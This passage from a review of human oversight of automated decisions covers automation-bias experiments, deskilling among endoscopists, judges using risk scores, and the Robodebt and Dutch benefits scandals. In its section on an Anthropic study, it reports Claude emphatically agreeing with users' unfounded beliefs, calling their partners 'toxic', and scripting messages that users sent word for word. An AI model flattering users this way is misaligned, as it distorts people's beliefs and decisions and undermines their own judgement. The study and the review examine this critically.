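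Doctors may do better with errors that a model makes by itself. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. The cardiologists usually spotted the fabrications, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. Because the 6.5% relies on their own reports, it may leave out fabrications they missed. They also described many of the errors as mild, whereas experimenters plant errors that are meant to matter and look plausible.

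### When the combination does worse

A reviewer must catch a system's errors and also leave its correct results alone. To measure both, researchers compare people who have AI's help with people alone and with the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI's help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

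The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46 of a standard deviation, but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One team used the same design for two tasks on which their AI was right 73% of the time. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

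This counts against the expectation that human review makes a good program better. An office has the most reason to buy a program when the program outperforms its staff, but that is also when staff corrections tend to do harm.

The same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone, by 0.53 of a standard deviation. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in these, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 of a standard deviation. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong, but their agreement with the earlier, manual analysis is reassuring. Combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled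 different parts of a task, though those studies may have differed in other ways.

There are exceptions. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with a model's help made more accurate diagnoses than either the students or the model alone. Comparing a person and a model together with the better of the two is also a demanding test, because an office can rely on the better one alone only if it knows in advance which one that is.

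### A reviewer with real control

In a hypothetical example, a program decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A reviewer with enough time and full authority to change the results reads every case. She corrects 20 of the program's 50 errors but also overturns 38 correct results. That leaves 950 + 20 − 38 = 932 cases right, 18 fewer than if nobody had reviewed them.

She is not especially careless. She catches 40% of the errors and overturns only 4% of the correct results. But there are 19 times as many correct results as errors, so even a low rate of false alarms does more harm than her corrections do good. With the same two rates, she would improve a worse program:

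| Right before review | Errors she corrects | Correct results she overturns | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 32 | 848 |
| 900 | 40 | 36 | 904 |
| 950 | 20 | 38 | 932 |
| 990 | 4 | 40 | 954 |

She helps as long as the program is wrong in more than about 9% of files. A real reviewer would probably intervene less as the program improved, but to help with the program that gets 950 right, she would have to overturn fewer than 20 correct results.

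The 20 people she helped are not enough to show that oversight improves accuracy. On these figures, an officer who approved everything unread would make fewer errors, although she would have control in name only. A defender of oversight could propose reviewing only the files on which people do better than the program, such as those where the unexplained income equals exactly one month's wages. Or he could argue that some errors matter more than others. If the 20 corrections prevented evictions and the 38 mistakes were small overpayments, the reviewer did more good than harm. But an office can make that argument only if it records both kinds of error, and wrongly overturned results are easy to overlook because a person has approved them.

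The figure of 932 does not refute those who defend oversight on grounds of responsibility, because the reviewer has meaningful human control and Susienka's objection to machine decisions never depended on accuracy. But these defenders have to accept 18 more wrong decisions, and the people affected did not choose to bear those errors so that someone else could be answerable. The defenders also have to show that answerability requires a reviewer on every file, since the head of the office could answer for the whole program and families who objected could still put their case to a person.

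### Remedies and what they cost

The most obvious remedy is to have the system explain its recommendations. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations can even make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For example, checking a path drawn through a maze is easier than finding one. In an experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an aid's wrong recommendations 60.6% of the time when its workings were more visible and 51.3% of the time when they were less visible, a difference that may be due to chance.

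Explanations may work better when people find out whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and system together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both, the pair tended to do better, but the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit. No experiment had varied feedback alone. Feedback also requires somebody to establish the right answer, which in a benefits office means investigating the file.

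Designers can also make it harder to accept a suggestion without thinking. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of doing this in 2021: making people wait for the AI's suggestion, showing it only on request, and having them commit to an answer first. Taken together, these measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* reports that three such measures failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

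Another drawback of deciding first is that people become attached to their answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) looked at ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's correct answer, people kept their answer 80% of the time. But when the AI was right and the person was wrong, people changed their minds only 34% of the time.

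The researchers therefore recommend keeping the two judgements apart, so that a person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer and a second person breaks any tie. In their calculations, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. When the AI was wrong, however, the method produced the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than giving people the advice did, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

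Money helps somewhat. When Shaw and Nave paid people 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether they were right, they rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, up from 20%. The experiment does not separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues offered ten cents for a right answer and took away ten for a wrong one, without feedback. Among people who could ask for advice, right answers rose from 11% to 16% and "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people with the same stakes and no AI. Making people responsible for accuracy has also reduced automation bias in flight simulations, according to *Check the box!*.

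Adding a second person may help less than managers expect. In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs of students made about as many errors as students flying alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no detectable effect, nor did telling students that they must check every instruction. Teaching them specifically about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce.

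A second system can warn people about errors in the first. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors consulted ChatGPT about six patients, and three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But doctors could over-rely on the traffic light too, and it will be least useful when all the models make the same mistake.

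### What a short experiment leaves out

Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the 2024 meta-analysis and found that its typical experiment consisted of one session with about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback. A single session cannot show whether people grow warier over several months, stop checking altogether or suffer a lasting loss of skill.

Researchers need many errors to measure how often people catch them, so their systems are often wrong a third or half of the time. People may watch a system less closely if it fails once in 50 files. But participants may also be more trusting than they would be at work, because they may reasonably assume that a university would give them a tool that works. A wrong answer costs them a few cents at most and harms no one else, whereas an officer's mistake could leave a family unable to pay its rent, and she has to answer to a supervisor. It is hard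 to say which of these differences matters most, so laboratory percentages should not be taken as estimates for any office.

These experiments also can't show how many officers lack the time or authority to overrule a system, since that depends on their employers. Shaw and Nave did test the effect of time pressure, giving some people 30 seconds per puzzle and others as long as they liked. Among people who used the chatbot more than once, those without a time limit got 20.4% of the puzzles right when it was set to answer wrongly, and those with the limit got 12.1%.

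## Field studies of professionals and chatbot users

Researchers who study people at work can look for changes that take months to appear, but they have to work out whether a change was caused by the system or by something else that happened in those months.

### Endoscopists in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which she finds at least one is a standard measure of her performance, and doctors with a higher share prevent more cancers. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen.

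Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how often doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The centres brought it in in late 2021 for a trial that used it only on some days, so the doctors still examined many patients unaided. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). Chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop (p = 0.0089), and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

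This is close to the natural test of the capacity claim, but other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. Detection rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those centres' first three months had been unusually good.

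Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI, which is also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such systems have raised the rate by about eight percentage points. If the patients in the two periods were alike, the doctors must have become so much worse within a few months that even AI could not make up for it. It seems more likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them may already have become worse at working without it.

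Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have paid less attention rather than lost a skill, since a few months is a short time to forget something practised for 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect roughly this, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when AI was helping them.

### Later studies of endoscopists

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

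| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was reliably worse at the end of the trial than at the start, but the trial can't rule out a modest loss. The experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher at the end, while the Polish estimate ranged from 47% to 11% lower. These Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the system, so they may never have come to rely on it.

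Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If having AI available makes doctors less attentive, the effect may disappear once the AI is removed. A study by Okumura and colleagues fits this explanation less well, because its doctors kept using AI for some examinations and their detection rate without it did not fall. But that study lasted three years, and improvement with practice could have hidden a decline.

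AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors in Kraków who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but it compared only six doctors. The drop in the other Polish study is an early warning that nobody has yet confirmed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

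### Three kinds of lost capacity

People use "deskilling" for three different losses. One is the harmless loss of a skill that is no longer needed, such as a benefits officer's quick mental arithmetic when a program reliably adds up a family's income. Another is the loss of a skill she needs to supervise the program, such as reading a wage slip. The third is the loss of her judgement about what the office should aim at, so that she stops asking whether suspicion alone is a good enough reason to leave a family without money.

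The endoscopy studies mainly concern the skill doctors need to supervise AI. AI misses some growths and marks some harmless patches, so doctors need to be able to recognize growths themselves. The researchers measured what doctors found without AI. Measuring how often doctors noticed a growth that the AI had missed would test this skill more directly. If a future system missed almost nothing and was always available, hardly anyone would need to find adenomas unaided, and a decline like the one in Poland would matter little.

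None of these studies tested judgement about aims. A doctor might miss more growths than she used to and still judge well whether a frail patient of 88 should have the examination.

### Judges and risk scores

Judges in Virginia seem to have kept pursuing their own aims when they received computed advice. In the early 2000s, courts there began using a score that estimated how likely people convicted of nonviolent felonies were to reoffend. If the score was low enough, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison, but the judge made the final decision.

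Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff for a lenient recommendation with those who scored just above it, since the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Those just below it were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the scores did influence judges. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

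The judges tended to depart from the scores in favor of young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they often got high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. Young defendants' risk of jail or prison rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants, when it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

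This counts against any general claim that people defer to computed advice. The judges had the authority and a reason to disagree, and they often did. Their disagreement doesn't show that a benefits officer will do the same when she has ninety seconds per file or when her managers punish her for disagreeing. Deference seems to depend heavily on how an institution treats the people who decide.

Judges' discretion did not clearly improve the results. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and the overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because judges were more often lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where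 judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black. Judges also used their discretion to be lenient to young defendants. Simulations in the later published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) suggest that if judges had strictly followed the scores, fewer people would have been incarcerated, but young people would have received longer sentences.

Stevenson and Doleac also doubt that judges predict as badly as simulations like Kleinberg's bail study imply. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may know the risk and think release is right anyway. That is a fair defence of her forecasting, but it does not justify a bail decision in New York, where the law did not allow such leniency.

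Judges seem more willing to follow advice that protects them. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright's explanation is that a mistake does the judge less harm if she can point to the recommendation when a defendant she released commits a crime. The dictators in Zurich delegated for a similar reason. But a judge who already wanted to be lenient and was afraid to be has used the algorithm to act on her own judgement.

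### Conversations with Claude

People choose to ask chatbots about personal decisions, such as whether to leave a husband, so chatbot conversations are a better place than courts or hospitals to look for people who hand over decisions willingly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, employed two of the study's four authors.

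The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. By this definition, deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. A conversation seldom reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

One Claude model screened out conversations in which the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. For value judgements, a user who occasionally asks Claude's opinion counts as mild. One who regularly asks it to settle questions such as whether she is a good person counts as moderate, and one who says she trusts only its ethical guidance counts as severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

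| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 50,000 with severe potential for distorted value judgements. The averages also include many conversations about programming. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind.

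In the cases counted under beliefs, users typically brought a theory of their own, for example that relatives were spying on them, and Claude agreed emphatically. These users were mostly not handing over their judgement. The other two categories are closer to abdication. In one, users asked "am I wrong" about a quarrel, and Claude declared their partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In the other, users asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" before replying, and appeared to send them word for word.

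A few users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. This looks more like a wish to be directed than anything in the experiments on delegation does. But severe cases of treating Claude as an authority occurred in about one conversation in 3,900, and some of them involved role-play. The classifier also wrongly flagged conversations in which users made Claude call *them* master.

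The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her own values, such as saying, as users often did, that she regretted a message Claude had written. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still approved more often than average.

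Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", but they could also reflect relief at having a difficult message written. To tell these apart, researchers would need to offer the same user an equally useful answer that left the decision to her, and see which she preferred. People who rate conversations are also unlikely to be typical users.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results, and outsiders can't examine the conversations to check its counts. But the researchers published their prompts so that others could study other chatbots, and a company that only wanted good publicity would probably not have reported that users like potentially harmful conversations. Claude also rated its own conversations, so the same tendencies that lead it to pass judgment on a stranger's husband may lead it to miss the problem when rating that conversation.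 More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so ratings that close could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones.

In its summary, Anthropic attributes the problem to people "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliges them. That description puts a lot of the responsibility on users, although Anthropic trains Claude to be obliging. It also poorly fits severely vulnerable users, such as those in an acute crisis. They appeared in about one conversation in 330, and potential for disempowerment was more common among them.

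A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of conversations. They pushed back against Claude in 21% of the conversations about relationships and in about 15% of the others. 22% of people mentioned having sought help elsewhere, such as from friends or professionals, so they were apparently treating Claude as one adviser among several. Others told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional, which is a different reason from wanting to be relieved of a decision.

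### After the conversation ends

Conversation records don't show whether a user sent the message she discussed with Claude, whom she would have asked if Claude had not existed, or what she would have decided then. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. They regard this as an underestimate, because someone who regrets a message a month later has little reason to go back and tell Claude. In the December sample, they found no case in which a user had actually adopted value judgements that were not her own, but a person may never notice that this has happened to her.

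The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time. Their figures on value judgements cover people's aims, which the endoscopy studies do not, but they show only that some people did not use their own judgement on a particular occasion. A woman who lets Claude settle one quarrel may decide everything else for herself, or she may ask it about every quarrel for years and gradually lose confidence in her own view.

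In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' views on dependence on AI, some participants said that delegating their learning had brought them better grades, while another reported needing to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. But people who now feel unable to decide without a chatbot may have been just as indecisive before they had one.

A better approach is to test people once they no longer have AI's help. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) points out that most analyses of conversations measure only how people perform with AI's help. The paper instead relates how people used AI on problems to what they could later do alone. Researchers could repeat such tests over several years, as long as the problems have right answers. To find out whether people have become worse at choosing goals, researchers would have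 to ask them for reasons as well as answers.

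## Public administration: failures on record and rules that require a human

Public inquiries into benefit scandals in Australia and the Netherlands give unusually good evidence of who controlled an automated system and who answered for the harm. Such inquiries can read an agency's internal emails and question its managers under oath, which researchers can seldom do. In both countries, officials used computers to look for overpayments and wrongly demanded money from many thousands of people. The officials may have deferred to their systems, as the charge of abdication implies, or they may have used the systems to carry out a policy they had already chosen.

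### Robodebt

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the Department of Human Services set their payments accordingly. The tax office held a figure for their income over the whole year. When the two did not match, officers used to investigate, for example by asking the employer for payroll records. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department then proposed a cheaper method, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. It was meant to recover overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year.

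The method, which became known as Robodebt, had four steps:

1. A program compared the fortnightly earnings a person had reported with their annual income in the tax records.
2. If the figures did not match, the department asked the person to explain, sometimes about a year so long ago that they no longer had the pay slips.
3. If they sent no better evidence, the program divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.
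4. It recalculated the benefit, and the department demanded the difference.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and correctly reports no earnings for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming benefits, although all her reports were true. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who reported to the royal commission, explained in The Conversation that averaging assumes steady earnings throughout the year. Many casual workers don't earn steadily, and neither do students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year.

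Staff had made about 20,000 of these checks a year, and the department could now start about as many in a week. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that debt notices went out without human oversight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Not all of them paid, and The New Daily (2023) reports that the department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

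Senior officials had plenty of warning. In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law on benefits, advised that averaging would not comply with that law, but the proposal to Cabinet left this out. Colleen Taylor, an officer who worked on the files, told her superiors that the debts were wrong. By the end of 2016 there was heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal also ruled against averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Instead of appealing to a court or stopping, the department went on averaging the incomes of people who had not complained. The government did not concede a test case in the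 Federal Court until November 2019, and a year later it agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion.

Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission, heard 115 witnesses, including mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In the preface to her report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she calls averaging a "patently unreliable methodology". She found it remarkable how little interest officials took in whether the scheme was legal, and how far they went to oblige ministers who wanted savings. In a sealed chapter, she referred several people for further investigation.

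Very little of this looks like deference. The calculation was simple division by 26, and ministers didn't need to believe it was more accurate than a person's pay slips. They wanted savings, and averaging produced them cheaply. They also never lost control of the program. The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging when it decided to in November 2019, and it could have done so three years earlier. The officials do fit one part of the definition of abdication, since they were unwilling to check the results or answer for them. But they refused in order to protect their own decision, not because they had given it to a machine. The strongest remaining argument against automation is that the department could never have afforded to make so many false demands by hand.

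### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays working parents a childcare allowance, but parents must pay part of the cost themselves. From 2012 the Tax Authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share, as NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) explains. It often reclaimed the whole allowance, and parents did not learn why. A mother who had received €10,000 and paid €200 too little of her own share might have to repay the full €10,000.

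From 2013 the authority also used a risk model, which learned from past cases to score applications for likely errors or fraud. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The highest-scoring applications went to an officer for checking, but the officer did not see what had raised the score, according to an Amnesty International investigation.

The model was only one way families came under suspicion. A fraud team also targeted whole childcare agencies. In 2014, without using an algorithm, it stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, before anyone had established which of them, if any, had cheated.

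Officials and judges had many chances to put things right. In 2017 an internal lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised the authority that it had treated the Eindhoven parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow it. Parents who went to court usually lost. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted that a parent could lose the whole allowance over a small shortfall. A parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

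The number of victims is uncertain. A widely used estimate is that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. The number of people compensated is a poor measure of how many the authority wronged, because the government later paid compensation more broadly. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports a newspaper investigation's finding that at least 20,000 of the parents who received €30,000 or more were not really victims.

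A second inquiry, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024), blamed all three branches of government for what had happened. Parliament had passed laws that erased the difference between fraud and mistakes. Agencies had to justify their budgets by the money they recovered, which encouraged them to look for fraud even where there was none. MPs and journalists had demanded tougher action. The courts knew what the policy was doing to people and ignored it.

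If the authority had chosen files by lottery instead of using the model, fewer of the parents it ruined would have been foreign nationals. That matters a great deal, but the parents it picked would still have lost a year's allowance over a small mistake. If the authority had kept the model but reclaimed only the €200, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but the authority would have ruined hardly anyone.

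Deference to a system played a larger part here than in Australia. An officer who opens a file because of an unexplained high score can hardly judge whether the suspicion is fair. The committee also found that agencies passed unsubstantiated risk scores to one another, which made the harm worse. But most of the deference was to other people, with officers following their managers and judges following what they took to be the will of parliament.

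### Scandals and ordinary offices

Parliaments set up inquiries into automated systems when they fail, so the inquiries cannot show how often such systems fail. That depends on how many are in use, and two disasters among four thousand systems would be a fairly good record. The inquiries also did not measure how many mistakes officers would have made by hand under the same rules. In both countries, automation came with harsh rules and pressure to save money, so it is impossible to say how much harm it would have done alone.

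Looking only at scandals may also make ordinary use seem better than it is. Someone who receives a false demand for A$150 may simply pay it, and if enough people do, nobody investigates. To find out how often systems ordinarily make mistakes, researchers would need to choose systems at random, reinvestigate a random sample of files from each, and compare the errors with those made before the system was introduced.

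The two cases can still refute a general claim, such as that people are safe as long as they can appeal to a human. Australians could appeal to a tribunal and Dutch parents could go to court, yet people in both countries were harmed.

### When a score is the decision

Lawmakers have nevertheless relied heavily on human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it and protects the people concerned, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least insist on human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

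The SCHUFA case concerned what counts as a "decision". A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and she asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because lenders generally do not have that information. If the lender's refusal alone had counted as a decision, she could not have got an explanation from anyone.

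The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that producing the score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court relied on the German court's description of how closely lenders followed the scores. By this reasoning, a fraud score is probably a decision if benefits officers stop payments nearly every time it exceeds 80, even if an officer formally makes the final call. But officers who check each case carefully will agree with a very accurate score just as often, and the ruling offers no clear way to distinguish them from officers who simply follow it.

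Governments also have more freedom than lenders to automate decisions. The GDPR's preamble says a law may authorise this for monitoring fraud and tax evasion, though the Court insisted that such a law must still let people obtain human intervention and challenge the result. Article 22 might not have helped the Dutch parents much, because the model only selected files, and what happened next depended on the officers and the law.

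In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword the article. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The existing wording applies for now. The member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, but talks begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

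### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further and sets requirements for the oversight itself. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires companies to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it.

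Statutes seldom draw so directly on a finding from psychology. But teaching Skitka's students about automation bias prevented only some of their errors, so awareness is a modest aim. Article 14 also mainly concerns design, and an override button does little for an officer whose managers punish her for pressing it. Another article partly addresses this by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to give its overseers the necessary authority and support.

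These requirements do not yet bind benefits offices. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as deciding on benefits, jobs or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An office that installs a fraud program in 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore run it for about three years before Article 14 applies.

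The EU AI Act would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt. Its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, and dividing annual income by 26 is such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies to automated processing of any kind.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, believes that rules that require a human can do more harm than good. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement.

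Green argues that people cannot provide the protection these policies promise. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Officials with real discretion often overrule an algorithm when it is right, as people also do in laboratory experiments. The policies that call for meaningful oversight do not define it.

Green thinks rules that require human oversight make a faulty system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to consult a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, a judge's discretion doesn't make it more accurate.

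Oversight rules can also shift blame to front-line staff, making them a moral crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but the department's leaders had chosen to use such a system.

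In the two benefit scandals, blame fell first on the claimants, whom officials treated as cheats, and later on ministers and senior officials, because the inquiries examined their conduct too. Green describes officials' overrides as mostly harmful, but whether an override is harmful depends on what the decision is meant to achieve. Some of the Virginia judges who departed from risk scores did so to be lenient to young people. The scores only predict reoffending, so we cannot conclude from them that those judges were wrong.

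Green opposes leaving decisions to algorithms alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight of it works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. The written justification might well have stopped Robodebt, since nobody could have shown that averaging annual income measures fortnightly earnings. Democratic approval is a weaker safeguard. The Dutch parliament itself passed the harsh laws, and voters angry about fraud may approve a bad system.

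### Reasons and appeals

Green mainly criticises human judgement when an algorithm produces a result. Defenders of human review can answer that people also need somebody to turn to afterwards. Loi and Spielkamp argue that officials are answerable only if they are able and willing to give their reasons, and if the people affected are entitled to ask for them. Making a program more accurate does not satisfy either condition. The woman in the SCHUFA case wanted to know what the agency held on her and to have mistakes removed, neither of which a better scoring formula would have achieved.

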